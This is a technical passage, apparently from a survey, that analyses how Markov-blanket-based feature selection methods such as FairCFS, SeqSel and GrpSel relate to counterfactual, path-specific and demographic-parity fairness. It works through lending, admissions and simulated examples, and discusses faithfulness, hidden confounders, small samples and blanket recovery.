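As before, three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women apply to the first department. Each year, each department plans to admit either 65 or 15 percent of its applicants. The first chooses the higher rate in nine years out of ten, and the second in one year out of ten. The records pool many years and include equal numbers of men and women. The overall admission rates are the same as before, at 60 percent for the first department, 20 percent for the second, 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women.

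FairCFS keeps the planned rate, the only member of MB(Y). The best model predicts admission whenever the rate is high and is right 75 percent of the time. It predicts admission for 70 percent of men and 30 percent of women, a gap of 0.4. That gap is twice the gap in actual admissions, for the same reason as in the lending chain.

Department isn't in MB(Y) yet. Suppose the first department's admission rate is always five percentage points above its planned rate, and the second's is always five points below. Department now affects admission directly, so it belongs to the Markov blankets of both sex and admission. FairCFS drops department because it is a child of sex, and keeps the planned rate.

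When FairCFS removes department, the estimated probabilities shift a little but the predictions don't change. With both columns, the best model also predicts admission in high-rate years and rejection in low-rate years, whichever department a person applied to. The gap stays at 0.4.

Someone who accepts department as a basis for the prediction would presumably accept the planned rate too, since sex influences the rate only through department. If they instead object to department because women were steered away from the easier department, the same objection applies to the rate. A person could accept the rate and reject department, but it is hard to think of a reason to do so. SeqSel handles this graph more sensibly, because it adds the rate if department is admissible and selects neither if the admissible set is empty.

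Real departments may admit at nearly the same rate every year. In the extreme case, each department has one fixed rate, so the department and rate columns carry identical information and faithfulness fails. Either column can then serve as the blanket of sex or of admission. If the search puts department in MB(S) and the rate in MB(Y), FairCFS keeps the rate. If the choices are reversed, it keeps department. If the search picks the same column for both blankets, FairCFS drops that column and selects nothing. The result may depend on how the software breaks ties.

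### Graph (d): a biased label

In the last graph the sensitive attribute affects the target directly:

sex S → manager's rating Y → bonus W

Suppose men and women do equally good work but managers rate men more highly. The rating copies sex with probability 0.8, and the bonus copies the rating with probability 0.9. Some ratings are missing, and the company wants to fill them in from the bonuses.

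Whether FairCFS lets the company use bonuses depends on whether the target may belong to MB(S), which Ling and colleagues leave open.

| Search for MB(S) covers | MB(S) | Test of bonus against sex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| features and target | {rating} | given rating | independent, keep |
| features only | {bonus} | nothing held fixed | dependent, drop |

If the company uses the bonus, its model assigns a good rating to 74 percent of men and 26 percent of women. The model is right 90 percent of the time, but this measures how often it agrees with the managers, not how well it judges the quality of anyone's work. A programmer who runs a standard blanket search on the whole table, including the target column, would get this model without making any decision about fairness.

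It is clearer how the other algorithms treat the bonus. Zhang and colleagues search for blankets only among the features, and SFCF-RI would reject the bonus in any case because it is associated with sex. Duan and colleagues' streaming algorithm also rejects it, because it adds only arriving features to its estimate of MB(S). SeqSel rejects the bonus unless someone declares the bonus itself admissible, since no other feature lies between sex and the bonus.

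The model fails both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. It would satisfy path-specific fairness only if people accepted the effect of sex on the ratings, and those who call the ratings biased are unlikely to accept it.

### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the result for one feature in each graph. The rates are for a model that predicts from this feature alone. The SeqSel results apply when nobody has declared the feature itself admissible.

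| | (a) Income | (b) Place of origin | (c) Planned rate | (d) Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the feature | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy with no features | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Positive rate, S = 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Positive rate, S = 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gap | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Part of the gap caused by S | 0.64 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
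| FairCFS | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps if Y may belong to MB(S) |
| SFCF-RI | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| SeqSel | Keeps if occupation is admissible | Drops | Keeps if department is admissible | Drops |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Path-specific fairness | Passes if the path through occupation is fair | Passes | Passes if the path through department is fair | Passes if the effect of sex on ratings is fair |
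| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If Y may belong to MB(S), FairCFS gives the opposite answer from counterfactual fairness in every column. It changes the predictions only on graph (b), where it removes a feature that S does not influence. These graphs are meant to separate the criteria, so they don't show how often such disagreements occur in practice, but the disagreements can arise in simple graphs with ordinary probabilities.

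SFCF-RI agrees with demographic parity throughout, because it rejects every feature associated with S.

### Adjacency, direction and permission

A variable's Markov blanket contains the variables that are adjacent to it or share a child with it, and together these screen it off from the rest. The blanket does not show the direction of the arrows, which counterfactual fairness uses to distinguish descendants of S from all other variables. Path-specific fairness also depends on which causal paths people accept, and the blanket does not show that either. For example, place of origin and occupation are both adjacent to S in their graphs, and FairCFS treats them alike although one is a cause of S and the other an effect.

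Blankets can nevertheless distinguish admission processes that have the same demographic parity gap. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two processes in which the admission rate for men is 14 percentage points higher than for women. In both, 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to the sciences, and the rest apply to the arts. In the first process, the sciences admit 80 percent of applicants and the arts admit 10 percent, regardless of sex. In the second, the university admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women, regardless of department. The blanket of admission contains only department in the first process and only sex in the second.

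Blankets may also detect discrimination that cancels out on average. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire women than men among younger applicants, and 20 points less likely to hire men than women among older ones. The average direct effect of sex is zero, but sex belongs to the blanket of the hiring decision because hiring still depends on sex once age is known.

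An auditor could therefore treat the presence of S in MB(Y) as a warning that the recorded decisions may depend directly on S, though S could also be in the blanket as a child or spouse of Y. FairCFS does not use this information. In both admission processes, it drops department because department is a child of sex, and it also leaves out sex itself, so it selects no features.

### When the criteria agree

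A blanket rule satisfies all the causal criteria in one fairly simple case, where S has no causes, the data are faithful, and there are no hidden common causes and no selection of who enters the data. A feature is then associated with S, with nothing held fixed, exactly when it is a descendant of S.

Faithfulness guarantees that every descendant of S is associated with S. Conversely, a feature associated with S must be connected to it by an open path, and when nothing is held fixed, a path is open only if it has no collider. The first arrow on the path points away from S because S has no causes. If a later arrow pointed back towards S, the path would contain a collider. So every arrow points away from S, and the feature is a descendant.

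In this case SFCF-RI, and the first phase of SeqSel with an empty admissible set, reject a feature for its association with S only when S influences it. Their models satisfy counterfactual fairness, demographic parity and, however the paths are labelled, path-specific fairness. A model that uses other features can still satisfy some of these criteria and violate others. In graph (a), a model based on income violates counterfactual fairness and demographic parity, but people who accept the path through occupation can accept the model.

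The condition on S also helps explain the dispute over whether counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are the same. They give the same verdict for graphs (a), (c) and (d), in line with the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022). *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity for the Berkeley graph without hidden common causes. A test that rejects parity there therefore also rejects counterfactual fairness, and needs no structural equations. Graph (b) shows that the implication fails when S has a cause that also affects the prediction.

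The opposite implication fails even when S has no causes, as in College I. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* argues that such violations are trivial to construct. A selection rule can prevent them by excluding sex and every feature associated with it.

Selection can also break the agreement. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men from two regions but women only from the first, and a model approves everyone from the first region. Region is not a descendant of sex, so the model is counterfactually fair, yet in these data it approves all the women and half the men. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) shows that, under its assumptions about how people enter the data, all counterfactually fair predictors satisfy parity if and only if "ignorability under selection" holds. Roughly, this means that among the people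 in the data, group membership is independent of how a person's variables would respond to a change of S. The paper also warns against fitting a causal model that ignores selection to such data. A predictor that is counterfactually fair according to the fitted model will satisfy parity on those data but has no further causal guarantee.

The condition changes slightly for criteria that hold some features fixed. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that, in the graphs it considers, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to conditional parity when no open path connects S with the features that S does not affect once the legitimate factors are fixed. In graph (b), treating place of origin as legitimate closes the path between religion and place of origin, and the model satisfies both criteria. But in College II, fixing department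 opens such a path, which is why its admissions failed conditional parity even though there was no discrimination.

Calibration, another statistical criterion, cannot replace a causal one. In both graph (a) and graph (b), 90 percent of the applicants the model approves in each group repay. The paper's condition under which calibration is equivalent to counterfactual fairness holds in graph (b), where the path between S and Y runs through a feature that S does not affect, but not in graph (a).

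FairCFS needs an extra condition to reach the same result as SFCF-RI. Besides S having no causes, every descendant of S in MB(Y) must also be a child of S. Removing the neighbours of S then removes all the descendants that matter. Consider a graph in which occupation Z affects repayment directly and so does the local cost of living C:

S → Z → Y ← C

Let sex and occupation Z be binary, with Z equal to sex with probability 0.9. Let C be a fair coin that is 1 for an area with a low cost of living, and let the probability of repayment be 0.1 + 0.5·Z + 0.3·C. The most accurate model with both features approves people based on occupation alone. It is right 75 percent of the time, and its approval rates for men and women differ by 0.8. FairCFS drops occupation and keeps cost of living. Accuracy falls to 65 percent, the gap in approval rates disappears, and the new model satisfies counterfactual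 fairness, path-specific fairness and demographic parity.

An analyst who knows that S has no causes can check for this condition without learning the graph, by testing each feature that FairCFS selects for association with S, with nothing held fixed. In the last example, the cost of living is independent of sex. In the lending chain, income is associated with sex, so it must be a descendant of sex, and the analyst has to decide whether the influence it carries is acceptable.

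## Assumptions about the graph and the data

The results so far mostly assume that the data are faithful to the graph and that the conditional independence tests are correct. When an assumption fails, a method can admit a feature that carries the influence of S, or drop a harmless one.

### Faithfulness

If the data are faithful to the graph, features that are each independent of S are also jointly independent of it, so a method can test them one at a time.

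Suppose a bank uses two versions of a paper form. Version 0 puts the box for women first, and version 1 puts the box for men first. The bank hands out the versions at random, and half the applicants are men. Its database stores the version (X₁) and whether the applicant ticked the first or the second box (X₂).

| Version X₁ | Box ticked X₂ | Sex S | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first (0) | woman (0) | 1/4 |
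| 0 | second (1) | man (1) | 1/4 |
| 1 | first (0) | man (1) | 1/4 |
| 1 | second (1) | woman (0) | 1/4 |

Suppose X₁ is the box an applicant ticked, X₂ is the version of the form, and S is the applicant's sex, each coded as 0 or 1. X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins, and S is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Half the people who ticked the first box are men, so the box alone reveals nothing about sex. The version alone reveals nothing either, but the two together determine the applicant's sex.

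With an empty admissible set, GrpSel runs three tests in phase one:

1. It tests the pair {X₁, X₂} against S, finds dependence, and splits the pair.
2. It tests X₁ against S, finds independence, and keeps X₁.
3. It tests X₂ against S, finds independence, and keeps X₂.

GrpSel therefore detects that the pair reveals sex but still admits both features, because it doesn't use the result of the first test again. SeqSel never tests the pair and also admits both. If repayment matches sex 90 percent of the time, the most accurate model using these two features approves every member of one sex and nobody else.

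The split relies on faithfulness, which fails here because sex affects the box number without being associated with it. Galhotra and colleagues' lemma that two fair feature sets remain fair when combined, which would guarantee a single largest fair set, also fails. Under their definition, a model may use the version or the box number, but not both.

When the admissible set is empty, a simple repair is to run a final test of all the selected features together against S. The repair is harder when there are admissible features, because different candidates may have passed with different subsets of them held fixed.

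FairCFS makes the same mistake if the version and the box number each predict repayment, so that both belong to MB(Y). Grow-shrink finds nothing when it searches for the blanket of S, because neither column on its own depends on S, and step 2 then admits both. Even if a better search correctly put both columns in MB(S), step 3 would still keep them, because each is independent of S when nothing is held fixed.

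An analyst can at least find such a blanket by working backwards. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, start with all the columns and repeatedly drop the one with the weakest link to the target, as long as the two are independent given the remaining columns. The box number depends on sex once the version is held fixed, so both columns stay. The disadvantage is that the early tests hold nearly every column fixed.

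In *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption, under which a dependence may stay hidden until up to k further variables are held fixed. Ordinary faithfulness corresponds to k = 0, and the form example needs k = 1. If the target is the parity of three coins (whether an odd number of them show 1), k must be 2, and an earlier relaxation designed for XOR fails. Their algorithm, kOMB, modifies grow-shrink so that it can add several variables at once.

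One test compared grow-shrink and kOMB on 100 records from a noisy version of the three-coin example. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect blanket and falls with every missing or false member. Grow-shrink scored 0.025, kOMB with k = 1 scored 0.05, and kOMB with k = 2 scored 1. The larger k also helped when the data were faithful but scarce, because a dependence that exists may not show up in a small sample. When the target was usually 1 if exactly one of three coins was 1, grow-shrink scored 0.313 and kOMB with k = 2 again scored 1.

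As k grows, the search takes more computation and its tests become weaker. On one standard network whose variables have many values, raising k from 1 to 2 reduced the score from 0.52 to 0.31, even with 5,000 records.

Unfaithful distributions may be rare, since Lee and colleagues cite proofs that they have measure zero, which roughly means that probabilities chosen at random would almost never produce one. But people design forms, codes and identification numbers, so a database may contain an exact XOR by design.

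### Hidden common causes and selection

If no hidden variable affects two recorded ones, and nothing about a person affects whether their record is in the data, every neighbour of S in the graph is a cause or an effect of S. Otherwise, a neighbour may be neither. Li and colleagues define the Markov blanket for data with both problems. They draw a double-headed arrow for a hidden common cause and a plain line for a link created by selection. The blanket of S then contains

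- its parents, its children and the variables joined to it by a plain line,
- the other parents of its children,
- every variable that can be reached from S or from one of its children along double-headed arrows only, and
- the parents of all those variables.

Suppose sex affects occupation, and the local job market affects both occupation and the length of people's commute. Housing costs affect both the commute and savings:

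sex → occupation ← job market → commute ← housing costs → savings.

If the bank records every variable, MB(S) = {occupation, job market}. If it doesn't record the job market and housing costs, the blanket becomes {occupation, commute, savings}. Savings is included because occupation and commute are both colliders on the path from S to savings, so holding them fixed opens the path. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls two variables collider connected if they are adjacent or if every variable between them on some path is a collider. With hidden common causes but no selection, the blanket of S consists of every variable collider connected to it, however far away.

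A standard search can miss such distant members. HITON-MB looks for spouses only among the neighbours of a neighbour, so it would find occupation and commute but not savings. If savings helps to predict repayment, FairCFS would test it in step 2 with occupation and commute held fixed, find dependence, and drop it. With the complete blanket, FairCFS would instead test savings in step 3 with nothing held fixed, and savings would pass. Sex has no influence on savings, so the lender would lose a harmless feature because the blanket was incomplete.

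Li and colleagues prove that a variable belongs to the blanket exactly when it depends on S given all the other recorded variables. One test per variable is therefore enough to find the blanket, but each test conditions on all the others.

They also prove that if any set of recorded variables separates S from a member of its blanket, some subset of the blanket also does. This extends the earlier result about FairCFS. With perfect tests and a complete blanket, FairCFS still removes exactly the neighbours of S, but these now include variables linked to S only by a hidden common cause or by selection.

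Selection can create such a link in a bank's repayment records, which cover only approved applicants. Suppose half the applicants of each sex have savings, and loan officers approved 80 percent of men regardless of savings, 80 percent of women with savings, and 20 percent of women without. Among the approved, 50 percent of men and 80 percent of women have savings. FairCFS would drop savings because it is a neighbour of sex in these records. A model that approves only people with savings would approve half of the applicants of each sex, but an auditor who checked it on these records would find a gap of 30 percentage points in favour of women.

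Li and colleagues give a similar example from biology. When researchers grow cells for many generations before measuring gene activity, the fastest-growing cells take over the culture. Two genes that both affect growth can then appear related although neither affects the other.

Hidden common causes and selection mostly make phase one of SeqSel reject harmless features rather than admit harmful ones. If sex influences a feature along a path that avoids the admissible features, sex and the feature stay dependent whether or not the bank recorded the variables in between. Selection doesn't close such a path, although its effect could cancel the path's effect if faithfulness fails.

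### More than one blanket

Faithfulness and a weaker condition called the intersection property each guarantee that a variable has only one blanket. The intersection property holds whenever every combination of values can occur, as *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) explains. When it fails, two sets of columns can contain equivalent information about the target, meaning that each predicts the target but adds nothing once the other is known. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) gives an example of a target with four blankets, two with three members and two with four.

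Suppose repayment depends on whether a borrower has a permanent job, and the bank records this only indirectly, in two columns for contract code and pension. The contract code is full-time permanent, part-time permanent or temporary. Permanent staff have a standard or enhanced pension, and temporary staff have none. Men and women hold permanent jobs equally often, but among permanent staff, women are more likely than men to work part-time. The type of pension is unrelated to sex.

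Either column shows whether the job is permanent, so MB(Y) can be {contract code} or {pension}. The blanket of sex is {contract code}. FairCFS gives one of two results:

- If the search for MB(Y) returns the contract code, FairCFS drops it and selects nothing.
- If the search returns the pension, FairCFS keeps it, and the lender gets an equally accurate model on which sex has no influence.

Which blanket the search finds matters a great deal for fairness but makes no difference for prediction. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, which concerns sets of genes that predict a disease, proves that a set is maximally predictive and has no redundant members if and only if it is a minimal blanket.

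Small errors in the data can change which features FairCFS selects. Wang and Wang prove that adding a little random noise to every variable outside one chosen blanket makes that blanket unique. If typists had entered one percent of the pensions wrongly, the contract code would be the unique blanket of repayment, and FairCFS would select nothing. If the errors were in the contract codes instead, FairCFS would keep the pension.

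Wang and Wang also describe a check for multiple blankets. The analyst finds one blanket, deletes one of its members from the data, and searches again. If the target is independent of the first blanket given the second, the target has more than one blanket. The analyst repeats this for each member. In the example, when the analyst deletes the contract code, the search finds the pension, which makes the contract code redundant. An analyst concerned with fairness could also use an algorithm such as TIE*, which looks for all the blankets, and then choose the one that S influences least.

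Exact equivalence may be uncommon in loan records, but near-equivalence is enough to cause problems in a finite sample. Wang and Wang cite breast cancer research in which several sets of genes predict survival about equally well.

### Too few records

A test rejects independence only if the records would be surprising under it, so with few records it rarely rejects, even when the variables are dependent. Ordinary feature selection loses a useful predictor when the test misses a dependence on the target, whereas FairCFS, like SeqSel and GrpSel, admits a feature when the test misses its dependence on S.

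One of the datasets that Ling and colleagues use covers 395 pupils in mathematics classes, with 32 features and gender as the sensitive attribute. The table below shows how the 395 records divide when a test of gender against a yes/no feature holds other yes/no columns fixed. The last column applies the rule of five records per combination of values.

| Columns held fixed | Groups | Average records per group | Records needed |
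|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 395 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.8 | 80 |
| 4 | 16 | 24.7 | 320 |
| 6 | 64 | 6.2 | 1,280 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.5 | 5,120 |

By this rule, a test on 395 records can hold at most four columns fixed. A test that holds eight fixed can fail badly. Suppose the feature is an exact copy of the sex column, half the pupils are girls, and the eight columns are independent coin tosses. Ling and colleagues use the G² test at a significance level of 0.01. It measures how far the counts in each group depart from independence, adds up the results, and rejects independence if the sum exceeds a threshold.

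With nothing held fixed, the sum is about 548 and the threshold is 6.6, so the test easily detects the copy. With eight columns held fixed, the threshold rises to about 312 because the sum now includes random variation from 256 groups. The sum itself falls to about 275 on average, because about 55 groups are empty and 85 contain a single pupil, so they contribute nothing, and a group of two contributes only if it has one boy and one girl. The test would therefore nearly always classify the copy of the sex column as independent of sex.

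Counting only the groups in which both columns vary would lower the threshold, but the test would then usually reject independence even for a column of coin tosses. Lee and colleagues consider the test too weak when the average count per combination is below five, and their software then switches to a different test.

FairCFS can make two such errors in a row. If the blanket search misses a weak effect of sex on a feature, that feature stays outside MB(S) and goes to step 2. Step 2 could catch the mistake, but is unlikely to when the blanket is large, because it holds all of MB(S) fixed.

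Searching over subsets makes FairCFS more likely to keep a feature that depends on S. If MB(S) contains eight variables besides the one under test, step 3 can try 256 subsets, and a single failure to reject independence is enough to keep the feature. A child of S depends on S given every subset, so FairCFS drops it only if all 256 tests detect the dependence. If the tests were independent and each detected it 99 percent of the time, all 256 would detect it only 8 percent of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because tests on the same records are not independent. But FairCFS must still admit the child at least as often as the weakest test misses the dependence, and the test that holds all eight variables fixed misses even a copy of the sex column.

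The same reasoning applies to SeqSel, which also needs only one non-rejection to keep a feature. The calculation for G² doesn't apply directly, because Galhotra and colleagues use a kernel-based test that doesn't divide the records into groups. Limiting the number of columns held fixed excludes the weakest tests and leaves fewer chances for a mistake. With eight admissible features, a limit of four reduces the number of subsets from 256 to 163.

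Another remedy is to presume a feature unfair unless the data show that any dependence on S is small. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* provides some of the tools. It estimates quantities such as the gap between two groups' average chances of a good outcome, corrects the bias that flexible learning methods introduce, and gives a confidence interval. An analyst could admit a set of features only if the whole interval lies within a tolerated range. With few records, the interval would normally be wide, and the analyst would reject the features. The paper notes that its estimators have limitations in small samples, and someone still has to choose the tolerated range.

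### The direction of the arrows

Even unlimited data are often not enough to determine the direction of arrows. The part of the lending chain from sex to income has the same conditional independences if both arrows are reversed, or if both point away from occupation, so a learning algorithm returns it with plain lines instead of arrows. Colliders can resolve the ambiguity. If the data also contain region, and region affects only occupation, then occupation is a collider between sex and region, and only the correct pattern of arrows fits the data.

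Zuo and colleagues sort the features by their relation to S in the graphs that fit the data and any background knowledge. A *definite descendant* of S is a descendant in all of these graphs, a *possible descendant* in only some, and a *definite non-descendant* in none. If the data contain only sex, occupation and income, the last two are possible descendants of sex.

Consider an example with religion as the sensitive attribute. Religion is linked to school and to neighbourhood, which are linked to each other only through religion. School and neighbourhood both affect a person's professional contacts. Three graphs fit the data:

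| Links with religion | School | Neighbourhood | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| religion → school, religion → neighbourhood | descendant | descendant | descendant |
| school → religion → neighbourhood | not | descendant | descendant |
| neighbourhood → religion → school | descendant | not | descendant |

The two arrows can't both point into religion, because school and neighbourhood would then be independent with nothing held fixed, and they are dependent in the data. At least one arrow therefore leaves religion, so contacts are a definite descendant of religion, although the data don't show which route the influence takes.

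Zuo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general criterion. They classify a feature T by collecting the first variable after S on each possible causal path from S to T that has no shortcuts. If there are none, T is a definite non-descendant of S. T is a definite descendant if S has a known arrow into one of these variables, or if two of them are not adjacent. Otherwise, T is a possible descendant. The algorithm checks this without listing all the graphs.

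The Fair model uses only definite non-descendants, and FairRelax adds the possible descendants to gain accuracy. In the religion example, Fair has no features to use, while FairRelax uses school and neighbourhood. Each is only a possible descendant, but in every graph at least one of them is a descendant. A model that gives weight to both is therefore almost certainly unfair.

If S has no causes in the graph, all links at S must point away from it, so no variable is left as only a possible descendant. Zuo and colleagues conclude that an analyst can then achieve counterfactual fairness as if the true graph were known. This conclusion applies to models that use only non-descendants of S. Models that use descendants and cancel the influence of S would still need the structural equations.

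When S has no causes, its descendants are exactly the features associated with it, so an analyst with perfect tests wouldn't need to learn a graph. If S does have causes but nothing in the data contradicts the assumption that it has none, the method treats every feature associated with S as a descendant. It may then drop causes of S, such as place of origin when S is religion, but it still drops all the true descendants.

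A small sample is more dangerous because the algorithm that learns the graph can miss weak links. When Zuo and colleagues learned a graph from the same 395 pupils' records, every feature except the four descendants of sex counted as a definite non-descendant, including any whose link to sex the algorithm had missed.

*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* extends the approach to criteria with an admissible set. A model is K-fair for K = A if it uses only admissible features and non-descendants of S. This condition is stricter than necessary. For example, when occupation is admissible in the lending chain, the condition excludes income, although sex affects income only through occupation.

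The paper therefore also proposes a model that can use every column, including S, and pays a penalty for unfairness during training. The training minimises

average prediction error + λ · |P(Ŷ | do(S = s), do(A = a)) − P(Ŷ | do(S = s′), do(A = a))|,

where λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. To calculate the penalty, the method adds Ŷ to the learned graph as a child of every variable. The paper proves that the result is again a valid partially directed graph, so existing methods for calculating effects apply.

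But the data must determine the penalty, and they don't always. When a model predicts from place of origin in the earlier example, religion has an effect of 0 on its predictions if origin affects religion, and 0.60 if religion affects origin. The same data fit both graphs, so someone has to supply the direction of the arrow.

Both papers on partially known graphs assume no hidden common causes and no selection. Li and colleagues' algorithm, LoCaLS, needs neither assumption. It learns a small graph around the target variable, keeps only the conclusions that would also hold in the full graph, and moves on to nearby variables until it has found all the target's direct causes and effects that can be identified from the data. Applied to S, it could sometimes show whether a neighbour that FairCFS drops is a cause of S, an effect of S or neither. It would not trace the influence of S beyond direct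 effects, so it would not show that income in the lending chain is a descendant of sex.

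## Experiments on simulated data with a known graph

Real datasets don't record what a woman's occupation and income would have been if she were a man, so an analyst cannot observe counterfactual predictions from them. In a simulation, the researcher writes the structural equations and draws the background factors, and so can compute a simulated person's exact counterfactual features by changing S and rerunning the equations with the same background factors. The trained model then scores both versions of the person, and any difference between the scores is an effect of S.

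### Counterfactual scores on random graphs

Zuo and colleagues ran this check on Fair, which uses only definite non-descendants of S, and on FairRelax, which adds possible descendants. They drew 100 random graphs for each size of 10, 20, 30 and 40 variables, with twice as many arrows as variables, and picked S and the target at random in each graph. Every variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. They generated 1,000 records from each graph and trained a linear regression on 800 of them. Unfairness is the average absolute difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, and prediction error is measured by root mean squared error.

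In the main experiment, the methods received the correct partially directed graph and the true direction of some of its ambiguous arrows.

| Features used | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables | Error, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including S | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.095 | 0.600 |
| All except S | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.075 | 0.601 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.009 | 0.755 |
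| True non-descendants of S | 0 | 1.065 | 0 | 0.766 |
| Fair | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 |

Deleting S removed less than a third of the unfairness. The unfairness scores of zero follow from the first lemma of Kusner and colleagues, so they mainly confirm that the code works. Fair's error was 78 percent higher than that of a model that leaves out only S with 10 variables, and 33 percent higher with 40. Most of the extra error comes from excluding the descendants of S, since knowing the whole graph would have lowered Fair's error only from 1.137 to 1.065.

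Results for individual graphs varied a lot around these averages. In about 10% of graphs, nearly every feature was a descendant of S, so Fair had almost no features to use. The loss of accuracy may also be different in lending. The noise in each variable had a standard deviation of at least 1.2, so a model that used only causes of the target could not have reached an error of 0.6. The models must have relied heavily on effects of the target, which a lender does not have when someone applies.

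In a separate run on graphs with 10 variables, FairRelax became fairer as the researchers revealed the directions of more of the ambiguous arrows. Its unfairness was 0.075 with 10 percent of the directions revealed, 0.023 with 30 percent, 0.018 with 60 percent and zero with all of them.

In practice an analyst has to learn the graph from the records, and Fair then loses its guarantee. When the graph was learned from the simulated data with GES, an algorithm that searches for the best-fitting graph, Fair's unfairness was 0.079 with 10 variables and 0.024 with 40. Across the four graph sizes, Fair still removed between 56 and 68 percent of the unfairness that remained after deleting S. Learning the graph raised FairRelax's unfairness from 0.023 to 0.084 with 10 variables and from 0.009 to 0.038 with 40, although Zuo and colleagues write that it makes little difference to FairRelax. With 10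 variables, Fair and FairRelax were almost equally unfair, so mistakes in the learned graph probably caused more unfairness than the arrows it left undirected.

### False alarms among many features

SeqSel and GrpSel don't learn a graph. Galhotra and colleagues simulated interventions on graphs with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 variables to check which features were safe. They report that both algorithms found the safe features, except for the omitted one described earlier, and that competing methods kept some biased features. They don't report how large an effect S had on any model's predictions.

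One experiment counted false alarms, which are features that were independent of S but that the algorithms dropped anyway. It used 1,000 generated records with between 100 and 1,000 features. SeqSel dropped about 5 such features out of 500 and about 47 out of 1,000. GrpSel dropped none with up to 900 features and fewer than 5 with 1,000.

The 5 false alarms among 500 features fit the usual threshold of 0.01, but the 47 among 1,000 are nearly five times the 10 expected. A phase-one test involves only one candidate, S and some admissible features, so adding other candidates shouldn't make it less reliable. The paper doesn't explain the jump or count missed dependences, which are the errors that make a model unfair.

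As the theory predicts, the number of tests grew in proportion to the number of features for SeqSel and more slowly for GrpSel. GrpSel needed more tests as the share of biased features rose.

In another run, Galhotra and colleagues changed the strength of some arrows in the test data, so that S affected the target differently than it had in training. Models built on the features from SeqSel or GrpSel still had equal error rates in both groups, but the difference in error rates grew by up to 15 percent for earlier methods that modify the training data. The result for the selected features makes sense, because if S can reach a model's inputs only through admissible features, strengthening its other effects can't change the predictions. But error rates also depend on the target, so a model can be unaffected by S and still have unequal error rates, as in the earlier example of lending by region.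 The exact equality is therefore partly a result of how the researchers built their data.

### How well algorithms recover a blanket

FairCFS and the other two-blanket rules depend on finding the right blankets. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) tested blanket recovery on 3,450 simulated prediction tasks, none of which involves a sensitive attribute. Each task has 1,000 records and 40 to 1,000 features. The researchers know each graph, so they can compare a model trained on the target's true blanket with one trained on every feature.

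Using the true Markov blanket usually reduced error. The median reduction was 35 percent for ridge regression, 24 percent for a neural network, 18 percent for TabICL and 12 percent for TabPFN, the last two being models pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables. It was only 4 percent for XGBoost's boosted trees and 2 percent for the LASSO, both of which already ignore many features.

In theory the blanket and the full table contain the same information about the target, so the gain comes from having limited data. For ordinary linear regression on n records with p features that include the blanket, the expected squared error is

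σ² · (1 + p / (n − p − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target. Suppose there are 1,000 training records and the blanket has 20 members. The expected squared error is then 1.02σ² with the blanket alone, 1.25σ² with 200 features and 2.50σ² with 600. In the experiments too, the benefit was small below 200 features and grew from there.

Blankets that algorithms discovered from the data did much worse. The table shows three algorithms, and its last two columns give the share of tasks in which the discovered blanket led to better predictions than the full set of features.

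| Features | Algorithm | True members found | Selected features that are members | Better than all features, ridge | Better than all features, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Grow-shrink | 69.1% | 84.4% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 43.2% | 76.4% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| 40 | GES | 33.0% | 82.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| 200 | Grow-shrink | 75.2% | 57.0% | 98.9% | 37.4% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 48.5% | 81.8% | 58.0% | 1.1% |

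GES finished none of the 100-feature tasks in the allotted time. The researchers ran the other two algorithms only up to about 200 features, where the true blanket was just starting to be useful.

The discovered blankets fail mostly because they leave out true members. This loses information that more records can't restore, whereas an extra feature only adds noise that shrinks as the data grow. Wan and colleagues estimate that TabPFN does better with selected features than with the full table only when the selection includes more than about 80 percent of the true members.

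An incomplete MB(S) is also a fairness problem for a two-blanket rule, because FairCFS may then admit a child of S. HITON-MB's figure of 43 percent may overstate this risk, since FairCFS needs to identify only the parents and children of S, which are easier to find than spouses. The blankets in the benchmark also tend to be large. In tasks with 40 features, the target's blanket has 4 to 36 members, and a sensitive attribute with fewer links would be easier to handle.

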